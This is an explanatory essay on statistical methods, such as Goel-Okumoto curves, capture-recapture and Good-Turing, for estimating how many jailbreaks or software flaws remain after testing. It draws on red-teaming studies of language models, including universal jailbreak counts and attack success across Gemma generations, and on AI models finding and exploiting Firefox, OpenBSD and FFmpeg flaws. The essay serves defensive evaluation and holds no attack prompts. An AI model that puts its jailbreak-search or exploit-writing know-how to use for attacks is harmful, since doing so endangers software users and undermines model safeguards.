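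The worst-case bound on the failure rate, N/(et), has the same problem because it depends on N, the number of weaknesses. FAR.AI's random sample of attacks on Grok 4.5 implies that over six million of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, though one good repair might block most of them. After 200 hours of testing, the bound is one failure every 544 hours if N is 1, and more than 11,000 failures an hour if N is six million.

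*Blind-Spot Mass*, which applies Good-Turing to gaps in what machine-learning systems have encountered, treats defining a "species" as a key step. Finer categories describe the risk better but leave fewer observations in each. For safeguards, a sensible unit might be the repair, so that two jailbreaks count as one if the same fix stops both. Software engineers count the same thing, and it is what a developer needs to know. But the developer can sort jailbreaks this way only after making the repair, and a fix such as retraining may stop half of one group and a third of another.

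Testers can also misjudge whether two finds are the same weakness. If one team's list is complete but testers match only 80% of the other team's entries to it, the capture-recapture estimate is 25% too high.

The count also depends on the rule for judging success. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) got success rates two to three times as high by counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as by counting only harmful answers. The counting scheme can also limit how many weaknesses are counted. Mitra's automated search sorted attacks into a grid of 288 cells and kept the best attack in each, so the count could never exceed 288 for any model.

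### When a repair changes the whole model

Growth models can account for some imperfect repairs. If every four repairs introduce one new weakness, the Goel-Okumoto curve keeps its shape, and its ceiling includes the weaknesses that repairs will add. Repairs to a language model are harder to account for because they may involve retraining, which can change thousands of responses at once.

A falling discovery rate after retraining can still be good news. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that searches a model for weaknesses and then repairs it. The share of attempts that found a weakness fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% after it. The paper gives reasons to doubt that another round would cut the rate by the same proportion, to 0.3%. The easy repairs had come first, as easy finds do, and the remaining failures were of a different kind, often involving debatable cases of harm. Removing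 them would typically have made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models on 25 datasets to see how far weaknesses depend on chance in training. Some pairs of models shared an initial training run and then had the same safety training, except for the order of the examples. The same attack template worked best on both models in 67% of cases. When the initial training runs also differed but used the same data, the figure was 27%.

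Most of the weaknesses were still shared. The prompts that most often got past one model got past a model from a different training run about 93% as often. Retraining therefore doesn't make the earlier finds useless, but it can reorder the weaknesses enough that those finds are a poor guide to the attacker's best option. The study tested models with a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems, and measured refusals, not harm.

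Mitra's comparison of four generations of Google's Gemma models shows that retesting with only old attacks can be misleading. Attacks developed on the other generations worked on Gemma 3 between 4.5% and 6.7% of the time. A fresh search against Gemma 3 produced attacks that worked 33.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the same kind of search against Gemma 2. A developer who replayed only the old attacks would have thought Gemma 3 was robust, even though it was weaker than Gemma 2 against fresh attacks.

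Weaknesses also moved between subjects. Success rates for cybercrime went from 47% in Gemma 2 to 83% in Gemma 3 and 2% in Gemma 4, while those for misinformation went from 17% to 80% and then 53%. A single curve for the total would have hidden these shifts. The comparison is limited because the generations differ in size and design, so each is more than a repaired version of the last, and because Mitra ran only three searches per model. A stronger judge confirmed 74% of the harmful answers it rechecked. Still, it is safer to restart the count after a major retraining.

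### Steady effort

A slowdown in discovery is evidence about the target only if the testers keep working as hard as before. In the example with 16 and then 8 finds, suppose the testers did only 50 hours of real work in the second hundred hours. They would have found 0.16 weaknesses per hour of work in both periods, and the ceiling of 32 would result entirely from the drop in hours worked.

Until 1975, software engineers fitted their reliability models to calendar time. Musa then proposed counting the time a computer spent running the program, and Lyu reports substantial evidence that this works better. AI testers could similarly count attempts or computing time. Neither measure is ideal for human testers, because a carefully planned attempt is worth more than a repeated one.

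How testers divide their time among techniques matters as well as how much time they spend. In *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (2022), Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues attacked a deliberately insecure practice website and recorded how long they spent on each tool and technique. Models that used this record predicted later finds significantly better than a well-known curve based on time alone. Red-teaming reports that give only total hours lack the data needed for such models.

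### What has been tried on language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a growth curve to the times at which testers found jailbreaks. The nearest work applies the same mathematics to other questions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the Goel-Okumoto curve as a special case of a model of AI agents, where the curve gives the chance that an agent has completed a task within a certain number of steps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses Good-Turing to study errors about facts that appear only once in training data. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture, on synthetic data, to estimate how many of an agent's actions are missing from its logs. It also cites a project that applies the method to security audits that language models carry out on websites.

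Developers could test growth models on their own records. The records would need to include the time and effort spent on each find, every repeat find, the date of every repair, and a definition of "weakness" set in advance. Developers could then fit a curve to the first half of a campaign and see how well it predicted the second half. Until someone publishes such a test, readers will have no record of past predictions by which to judge a claim that a safeguard has only a few jailbreaks left.

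### When the searcher runs out of ideas

Even with good data, N counts only the weaknesses that these testers could eventually find. Böhme states that a fuzzer's statistics hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The discovery curve looks the same whether finds decline because few weaknesses remain or because the testers have used up their methods.

Suppose the safeguard with 24 finds by hour 200 has another 100 weaknesses, and the testers would find each of these at a rate of once per million hours. In 200 hours they would expect to find 0.02 of them, so their record would almost certainly be the same as if the 100 didn't exist. Goel-Okumoto would still give a ceiling of 32. A better-equipped attacker who could find each of the 100 at a rate of once per thousand hours would expect to find the first in about ten hours.

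The estimates are therefore more useful for deciding to continue than for deciding to stop. If 40% of successful attacks are of kinds seen only once, the testers know they have more to find, and a stronger attacker who can also use their methods probably has at least as much. If the figure is 1%, they have learned only that more of the same search would find few new kinds of attack.

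## How well have discovery curves predicted real security flaws?

Forecasts of security flaws have a track record in ordinary software, but not yet for jailbreaks. Since the early 2000s, researchers have fitted curves called vulnerability discovery models to the security flaws reported in operating systems and browsers, usually after release. Most of these curves resemble reliability growth models, but the data are harder to interpret. A company can record how hard its own testers worked, but outsiders find many of the flaws in released software, and nobody records how many outsiders looked, for how long or with what skill.

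### Three accounts of discovery

Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, gave a reason to expect a very slow decline. A large program has many flaws, and some are far harder to find than others. After t hours, testers have removed most of the flaws that take less than t hours to find, so the next one takes roughly as long as all the testing so far. The chance of a failure in the next hour is then about

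K/t

where K depends on the program's initial quality. Bishop and Bloomfield had derived a similar expression as an upper bound. Anderson argued that real programs stay close to it over a wide range of testing times. On this account the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time, so people find as many in the third and fourth years together as in the second. Later researchers named the curve the Anderson thermodynamic model, after an analogy used to derive it.

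The same reasoning shows why having many obscure flaws favours attackers. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about one in a thousand.

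Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for two trends in the published record: a straight-line rise or fall in the number of flaws found per quarter, and the exponential decline of the Goel-Okumoto model.

Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, expected discovery to speed up before it slows down, because few people examine a product that few people use. In their logistic model, the rate of discovery is

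A × Ω × (B − Ω)

where Ω is the number of flaws found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A is a constant. The factor Ω represents the growing attention a product gets as it spreads, and B − Ω represents the flaws still to be found. The total found by time t is

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

where C is another constant. The curve is S-shaped and has three phases. In the learning phase, people are getting to know the product and the rate of discovery rises. In the linear phase it is roughly steady, with its peak when people have found half of B. In the saturation phase it falls towards zero.

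Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute saturation partly to fading interest, as users move to a newer version, and partly to a shortage of flaws. But their equation has no term for fading interest, so if people stop looking, the fitted B comes out lower, just as it would if the product had fewer flaws.

### What became of the early forecasts

In June 2006, Colorado State University, where Alhazmi and Malaiya worked, reported on three forecasts that it credited to the logistic model.

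| System | Known flaws at the time of the forecast | Forecast | Known flaws in June 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | 172 | 294 to 410 eventually | 250 |
| Windows XP | 88 | Rapid growth | 173 |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 117 | Very few more | 117 |

The Windows 2000 count was consistent with the forecast but did not confirm it, because people were still finding flaws and the total could have ended up above or below the range. The forecast was also less precise about the remaining flaws than about the total. With 172 flaws already known, it implied that between 122 and 238 remained to be found, so the upper estimate was about twice the lower one.

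The Windows XP flaw count nearly doubled in about 17 months, in line with the forecast of rapid growth. But the logistic curve that Alhazmi and Malaiya had fitted to the first 88 flaws levelled off at 107.5, which was too low. They had expected more flaws than that because XP had 40 million lines of code, compared with 15 million in Windows 95.

The other curves did little better. Four of the five that Alhazmi and Malaiya tried had fitted XP's record well. Extended to June 2006 with their published parameters, these four give between about 105 and 140 flaws, all far short of 173. Their long-run predictions differed much more. The exponential curve had a ceiling of about 5,629 flaws, more than fifty times the logistic one, although both had passed the same test on the same data. Its ceiling was almost the same for Windows 95 and Red Hat Linux 6.2, which suggests that the number came from the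 fitting procedure and had little to do with the flaws.

### Few flaws, or few people looking?

The Red Hat forecast appears to be the most accurate of the three because nobody reported a new flaw, but the count would have stayed at 117 whether version 6.2 had no flaws left or hundreds that nobody was looking for. Red Hat had released version 7.0 in August 2000, only five months after 6.2, and by 2006 few people had a reason to search a six-year-old version.

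Old versions of other software show the same problem. In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) pointed out that researchers no longer looked for flaws in Firefox 2.0 and reported only those they found while working on later versions. Rescorla noticed that people who find a flaw often seem to check only recent versions for it, which makes old versions look safer than they are.

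A long list of known flaws is just as hard to interpret. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, warned against using a product's history of bugs to judge its current security. It is better to ask who has audited the product, how extensively, and how complex the flaws they found were. There is some evidence that the simple flaws are gone if skilled auditors now find only complex ones, but not if the curve is merely flat.

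### Thirty browser releases

Before Nguyen and Massacci's study, only the models' inventors had tested them. Nguyen and Massacci collected the flaws reported in 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. Databases count flaws differently. One Firefox problem, for example, was a single entry in Mozilla's security advisories but three in its bug tracker. So they built 96 data sets with different definitions of a flaw. They fitted eight models to each release's record as it stood after six months, seven months and so on, which produced more than 32,000 curves.

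A good fit scored one point, an inconclusive fit half a point and a rejected fit zero. A model counted as inadequate if its average score fell below 0.5, which is a low bar because a model with only inconclusive fits would still pass. The statistical test also treated each month's running total as a separate observation, even though each total included all the earlier months, so the results are only a rough guide.

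Anderson's model and Rescorla's straight-line trend failed no matter how long the software had been out. The other six models were adequate in the first year after release. Over the next two years, the S-shaped curves, including the logistic one, fit the data better than the rest. From about the fourth year, no model fit the data well.

These results don't refute Anderson's reasoning, which was about hours of testing, because the curves measured time in months since release. If a browser attracts more attention as it spreads, people may test it far more in its tenth month than in its first.

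To test prediction, Nguyen and Massacci fitted each model at one date and compared it with the flaws reported over the following months.

| Age of release at time of forecast | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | Straight line best | Straight line borderline, others inadequate | None adequate |
| 12 to 24 months | Logistic best | Logistic best, and adequate from about month 18 | None adequate |
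| 24 to 36 months | S-shaped curves adequate | Logistic best | None adequate |

The straight line in this table is the simplest of the eight models. The total grows by the same number every month and has no ceiling, so the line cannot be used to estimate how many flaws remain. The best model for a young product therefore could not show when the search was nearly complete. The S-shaped curves reliably predicted a year ahead only once a release was at least 18 months old, and by then many releases had been replaced.

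Movahedi, Cukier and Gashi (2019), in *Vulnerability Prediction Capability*, also found that the standard curves predicted poorly. They fitted nine models to the flaws reported before 2016 in four operating systems and four browsers, and used them to forecast the next three years. A neural network forecast most accurately for all eight products. It predicts each 30-day total from recent ones, without being tied to a particular shape of curve.

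Fixed curves may have had trouble because discovery sped up after the period used to fit them. In all eight products, the six-month average rate of discovery peaked after 2015, when that period had already ended. People reported 2,628 flaws in Linux between 2016 and 2018, compared with 3,184 in the previous 22 years. Each product's record combined all its versions, so some of this increase may have come from newly written code.

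### Do security flaws run out?

People find and repair flaws to leave fewer for attackers. If a product has so many flaws that repairs barely reduce the number left, attackers can find others.

Rescorla examined four systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999.

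The data were consistent with either a constant rate of discovery or a substantial decline. The best-fitting exponential curve for FreeBSD had the rate halving about every two years, but the margin of error was so wide that the apparent decline could have been chance. With 39 flaws spread over about three years, even a fairly rapid decline would be hard to detect.

For *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter chose the free operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If its flaws showed no sign of running out, those of less carefully maintained systems presumably wouldn't either. They also used better data than Rescorla, who had relied on a database that often listed the affected versions incompletely. Ozment and Schechter searched the source code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared.

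Ozment and Schechter identified 140 security flaws in OpenBSD that people had reported between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the first version they studied. People found 55 of these older flaws during the first seven release periods, which lasted about six months each, and 32 during the next eight, so the rate fell from about eight per period to four. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence of this decline, but it was slow, and the older flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

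The decline also took years to appear. People found 27 of the older flaws in the first two years and 28 in the next year and a half, so someone who checked after three and a half years would have thought discovery was speeding up. The researchers' estimate of the decline also changed. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had found a faster decline that began earlier, but according to a note later added to the paper, readers should use the 2006 results instead.

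The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rescorla could not detect a decline in short, noisy records, while Ozment and Schechter detected a slow one in a longer, cleaner record of OpenBSD, an unusually careful project. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and added 1,630 flaws from nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both products had become more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. The number of flaws in old code can therefore fall if people keep repairing it, but this takes years, and new code brings new flaws.

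Fading interest might explain part of the OpenBSD decline, because Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. It is a weaker explanation here than for Red Hat Linux 6.2, because at least 61% of the code in the latest OpenBSD version had not changed since version 2.3, so anyone searching the current system was still searching mostly old code. But Anderson notes that experienced testers concentrate on recent additions, where they expect most of the bugs, so old code can lose attention even while people still use it.

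### Counting effort as well as time

One way to separate the effect of flaws on a discovery curve from the effect of attention is to measure the attention. Alhazmi and Malaiya had also proposed a model that replaced calendar time with use, measured by how many computers ran the software and for how long. It fitted very well, but they warned that the data can be very hard to collect. Use is also an imperfect measure of searching, since millions of people can use a browser without looking for a flaw.

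Records of who repairs flaws are easier to get. Neuhaus and Plattner examined 292 flaw reports for Mozilla's software and 21 for Apache Tomcat, a web server program, in *Software Security Economics* (2012). In both projects, the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have led to more fixes, or more flaws may have drawn in more people. Either way, a fall in fixes could partly reflect a smaller workforce.

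Sorrentino and colleagues avoided the shortage of data by searching for flaws themselves. In eight sessions of about five hours, they found 43 flaws in their practice website, using two testing tools and manual inspection. They fitted each model to the first seven sessions and used it to predict the total after the eighth. The logistic curve, which used only session length, was wrong by about 2.4 flaws, while the best model that used the time spent on each tool was wrong by 0.3.

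Sorrentino and colleagues got part of the improvement from a simpler change, measuring time in the logistic curve by the total time spent on the three activities. This reduced the curve's error to 1.3 flaws. Only three of their eight more detailed models did better, and one did worse than the original logistic curve. The model they would have chosen by a standard measure of fit was also very accurate, so the result doesn't depend entirely on choosing the best model after seeing how each performed. But the result comes from one prediction about one practice website.

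These models also require the amount of testing effort in the period they forecast as an input. To predict the eighth session, Sorrentino and colleagues used the time they actually spent on each tool in that session. A developer could use the planned effort for next month's testing, but wouldn't know how many hours unknown attackers will spend or which tools they will use.

### When the searchers change

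Suppose people have been finding two flaws a month in a product. There may be 20 flaws left, each with a 10% chance of discovery in a month, or 100 left, each with a 2% chance. Both explanations fit the record and imply about two finds next month if people search as hard as before. If they search five times as hard, they will find about eight flaws next month in the first case and about ten in the second, rather than two. If they keep searching that hard for a year, they will find practically all 20 in the first case and about 70 of the 100 in the second.

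In Anderson's formula, protection also depends on how efficiently attackers search compared with testers. If searching is ten times harder for everyone, testers remove fewer flaws, but the remaining ones are harder for attackers to find by the same factor. The two effects cancel out, so testing protects the product as well as before, unless attackers have better tools than the testers had. With K equal to 1, 10,000 hours of testing would hold off an equally capable attacker for about 10,000 hours on average, but it would hold off an attacker who searches ten times as efficiently for only about 1,000 hours.

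Even this assumes that the attacker finds the same kinds of flaws as the testers, only faster. Anderson describes it as well known that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then quickly show several bugs when a second person takes over. The second tester's different habits and interests are enough to cause this, even without more skill or longer hours. A curve fitted to the first tester's finds would have been nearly flat at the handover. Such a change can also affect many products at once, as in the surge of AI discoveries in 2026.

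## What happened when stronger AI searched software that had already been tested?

The web browser Firefox comes close to a natural experiment, because the way it was searched for flaws changed abruptly in early 2026 while much of its code stayed the same. Mozilla, the browser's developer, already had a security team that attacked Firefox every day with fuzzers and by hand, and it paid outsiders for the flaws they reported. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April. A forecast for April based on the 2025 trend would have been too low by a factor of at least 14.

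### From 22 flaws to 271

Early in the year, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. This work led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mozilla rated 14 of those flaws high severity. Anthropic then let Mozilla try an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model released only to selected companies and open-source developers. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws this model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

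The share of high-severity flaws was almost the same in both searches, at 64% and 66%. If the first search had left only minor flaws behind, that share should have been lower in the second, much larger set.

A high rating means that ordinary browsing, such as opening a web page, can trigger the flaw. It doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that contains the damage, so attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get that far. Mozilla also rarely builds an exploit before rating a flaw. It looks at the type of crash and assumes that someone with enough time could exploit the flaw.

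Mozilla published 12 of the reports behind its recent fixes. One flaw was 15 years old and another was 20, so both had survived well over a decade of testing. A third was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. Mozilla chose the 12 somewhat arbitrarily, so they don't show how old a typical flaw was.

### Model, tools or effort?

The model, the tools around it and the amount of work all changed within about three months. Mozilla's breakdown of the April fixes helps separate their effects, but it gives only approximate figures for the last three internal groups, each roughly a third of 111 fixes.

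| How the flaw was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models with the same tools | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Subtracting Mythos Preview's finds leaves about 115 fixes in April, more than five times the 2025 average of 21.5 a month reported in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Without Mythos Preview, the total might have been higher than 115, since other searchers would probably have found some of the same flaws.

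Better tools explain part of the rise. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. The newer models work inside a harness, software that lets a model run the browser and requires it to confirm each suspected flaw with a working test. After Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built its own harness and first ran it with Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic had used. Mozilla's engineers, who know Firefox well, found dozens more flaws, according to the company's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

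The effect of a stronger model is clearest in tests that change only the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in at least 150 cases, level 2 in about 100, and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two levels and took full control of ten programs. The stronger model caused two to four times as many crashes, depending on whether the two counts for Opus 4.6 overlap.

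The gap was far wider when the models had to exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave both models the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

If the crash test is a fair guide, a better model explains a few-fold increase in the number of flaws found, and much of the twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 came from tools and effort. It may not be, because finding a flaw in Firefox may take more skill than finding a crash in a smaller program. Neither of Mozilla's accounts gives the computing time, so outsiders can't work out how many flaws each model found per hour. The April total also includes results from earlier work, because the team had been searching since February, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

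Separating these causes matters less for deciding when to stop testing than for research, because a later attacker may have all three advantages.

### A model with two groups of flaws

A calculation shows how a product can look thoroughly tested just before such a surge. Suppose a program has 30 easy flaws and 300 hard ones, and the first searcher finds each easy flaw at a rate of one in a hundred per hour and each hard flaw at one in a million. The Goel-Okumoto formula gives the expected number of flaws found in each group.

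In 400 hours, the first searcher finds on average about 29 of the easy flaws and 0.12 of the hard ones. A second searcher, 1,000 times faster at finding the hard flaws, finds on average 300 × (1 − e^(−0.4)), or about 99, of them in the same time.

| Hours of searching | First searcher's finds | Second searcher's finds (hard flaws only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 19 | 29 |
| 100 to 200 | 7 | 26 |
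| 200 to 300 | 3 | 23 |
| 300 to 400 | 1 | 21 |

The first searcher's record is what a tester hopes to see before stopping. Fitting a curve to it would give an estimate of about 30 flaws in total, because the record includes almost none of the 300 hard ones.

Fixing the 99 flaws found in the second search gives little protection. An attacker with the same abilities would have needed 3.3 hours on average to find a hard flaw before that search, and needs about five hours afterwards, because 201 hard flaws remain. The defender gains much more by continuing to search.

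| Hours of search by the faster defender | Hard flaws left | Average time for an equal attacker to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3.3 hours |
| 400 | 201 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 15 | 67 hours |
| 10,000 | almost certainly none | – |

A hundred copies of an AI searcher could do 10,000 hours of work in about four days, so on these assumptions the defender can finish the search quickly.

But the program could also have a third group of 3,000 flaws, each of which the second searcher has only a one-in-a-billion chance of finding per hour. In 10,000 hours, the second searcher would find 0.03 of them on average. Its record would then look as clean as the first searcher's did and be as poor a guide to what the next searcher would find. Real flaws probably don't fall into neat groups, but any wide spread of difficulty has a similar effect.

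### The record after April

If the new searchers were using up Firefox's flaws, the number of fixes should have fallen after April. This is hard to check because Mozilla changed how it counts bugs in its public security advisories, which list flaws by CVE number, an identifier in an international catalogue. Mozilla used to put many internally found bugs under one number, so three entries in the Firefox 150 advisory covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each bug now gets its own entry, and they warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

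| Firefox release | Date in 2026 | Entries in the advisory | Entries covering a group of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | 19 May | 31 | 3 |
| 153 | 21 July | 63 | 3 |
| 154 | 18 August | 58 | 4 |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 | probably none |
| 160 | 10 November | 99 | probably none |

The first three rows come from Mozilla's advisories. The count for Firefox 159 is from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), and the count for Firefox 160 is from 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026). Security NEXT and 窓の杜 are Japanese news sites.

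Mondoo's *MFSA-2026-46* (2026), a catalogue page for the Firefox 151 advisory, lists 155 references behind the 31 entries. If each reference is one bug, Mozilla fixed roughly 39 bugs a week in the four weeks before that May release. By autumn Firefox was coming out about every two weeks, so the last two rows work out at roughly 84 and 50 a week, compared with an average of about five in 2025.

These figures leave out the small updates between releases, and some of the later flaws were probably in new code. Even so, the figures show no steady decline from May to November. Outsiders also kept finding flaws after Mozilla's spring campaign. Entries for a single bug, most of which credit outside researchers, rose from 28 in May to 60 in July, then fell to 54 in August. Eight of the July and August entries credit one researcher at OpenAI.

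In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI credits the model with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also showed that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. Some of the 81 are probably included in October's total, since Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159.

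OpenAI found these 81 flaws after Mozilla had been searching with AI for months. That is almost half the number of high-severity flaws that Mythos Preview had found for Firefox 150. Mozilla's scans had concentrated on selected parts of the code, so OpenAI may have looked where Mozilla hadn't, and GPT-6 Cyber is not necessarily better at finding flaws than Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's Linux results are a cleaner comparison because both models used the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that OpenAI passed 304 critical findings to the Linux developers.

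### Other well-tested software

OpenBSD is a good test of whether new searchers can find flaws in carefully maintained code, because the number of flaws in it had slowly declined over many years. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on it about a thousand times for under $20,000. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

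Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so often that there are whole papers about fuzzing it, cost about $10,000. The most striking result was a flaw that had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, though the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a real attack.

New models have also found serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI reports that its researchers used its Daybreak Red model to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to escape one of its sandboxes. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one Chrome update in October fixed 52 flaws, four of them critical, but that count doesn't show how many AI had found. In September, Kovacs described a Google analysis in which flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to let attackers run their own code remotely.

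Some searches found much less. After a thousand runs, the worst flaw found in OpenBSD would let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. In the test with 7,000 starting points, more than 90% of Mythos Preview's runs caused no crash. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. These results suggest that careful engineering still makes a difference, but they don't show that the programs are nearly free of flaws. A single run per starting point is a shallow search, and a later model may do better.

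Searches in which a stronger model found nothing are probably more common than the public record suggests. A company that releases a new model has good reason to describe its most impressive finds, while null results rarely make the news.

### Running out, or repeated jumps?

The Firefox record fits repeated jumps in discoveries better than a dwindling supply of flaws. Within a year, searchers using Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber each found serious flaws that earlier searchers had missed. The autumn releases also contained more fixes per week than the main release in May.

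The number of remaining flaws may nonetheless be falling. Mozilla and OpenAI have removed hundreds of flaws, and there might have been more new finds without those repairs. In OpenBSD, a real decline took years to become visible.

A controlled test could separate the two. Researchers would take one old version of Firefox, have each model search it with the same harness and budget, and compare the results. They would also run the older model a second time, because a second search often finds something new even with the same model. Only the newer model's advantage over that second run would count as a jump. The newer model's training data may include the published fixes, so the test would work best with flaws that are still secret.

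### Can defenders find them all?

Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively. It reasons that attackers benefit when skilled people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months looking for one flaw, while a defender can't search everywhere with the same care. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks.

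The two-group model supports this if there is no third group. Mozilla responds to that possibility by saying it has seen no AI-found flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to continue because people designed Firefox in separate parts so they could reason about whether it works correctly.

The remark is less reassuring about past testing. An elite researcher "could" find a flaw even if it would take a million hours, as the first searcher in the model could. The 15- and 20-year-old flaws were apparently of a kind that experts understand, yet they went unfound through years of expert attention. It is also easier to believe that a person could have found a flaw once you have read a clear explanation of it. Mozilla may be right that future models won't discover incomprehensible kinds of flaw, but they may still find many more of the familiar kinds.

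Flaws are also "finite" only in code that doesn't change. Developers keep adding code, and Mozilla itself warns that AI-written programs may become too complex for people to understand. The difficulty of finding flaws could then grow as fast as the search improves. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can fix flaws and get the updates to users quickly. Mozilla had more than 100 people to help, but many open-source projects have only a handful of volunteers. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

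### Removing a whole class of flaw

Mozilla's most durable success may have been an earlier change to Firefox's design. In recent years, several outside researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with built-in objects in its privileged main process. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers later saw in the harness's logs that AI models had made many attempts to escape this way, and that the new design had stopped them.

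These failures are better evidence than an ordinary test that finds no flaws, because the engineers know why the attempts failed. If the design makes that kind of tampering impossible, extra skill doesn't help unless the attacker finds a way around the design.

Isolating code and using safer programming languages don't stop every attack. One of Mozilla's 12 published reports describes an escape from a tool that Firefox uses to isolate other developers' code. Languages such as Rust prevent many common memory errors, but Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a language of this kind. These languages usually let programmers switch off the protection where they need direct access to memory, and the flaw was in one of those places. Rewriting old code also takes a long time, and Mozilla says it can't stop everything else to replace decades of C++.

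### How far the lesson applies to AI models

A developer whose red team has stopped finding jailbreaks is in the same position as the first searcher in the two-group model. It can at least prepare for a better searcher by building a jailbreak search harness that works with any model. Mozilla could switch to Mythos Preview quickly because its own harness already worked with any model.

Jailbreaks of AI models are harder to confirm than software bugs. Software tools can reliably confirm that a program has misused its memory, and all 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to Mozilla were real. No tool can confirm a jailbreak as reliably, and FAR.AI's automated judges missed almost a quarter of the successful ones. A stronger searcher could therefore find a jailbreak that the tester's judge misses.

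Software flaws and jailbreaks differ even more in how they are repaired. Mozilla's engineers could trace each flaw to particular lines of code, change them and rerun the test that had exposed it. Engineers could not repair a jailbreak this way, and a single repair might fix all 271 jailbreaks on a list, or each might need its own.

The claim that flaws are finite is also less useful for language models. A browser can in principle work correctly on every web page, so engineers can keep removing flaws without making it worse. Nobody has specified what a language model should do with every possible text, and OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any language model.

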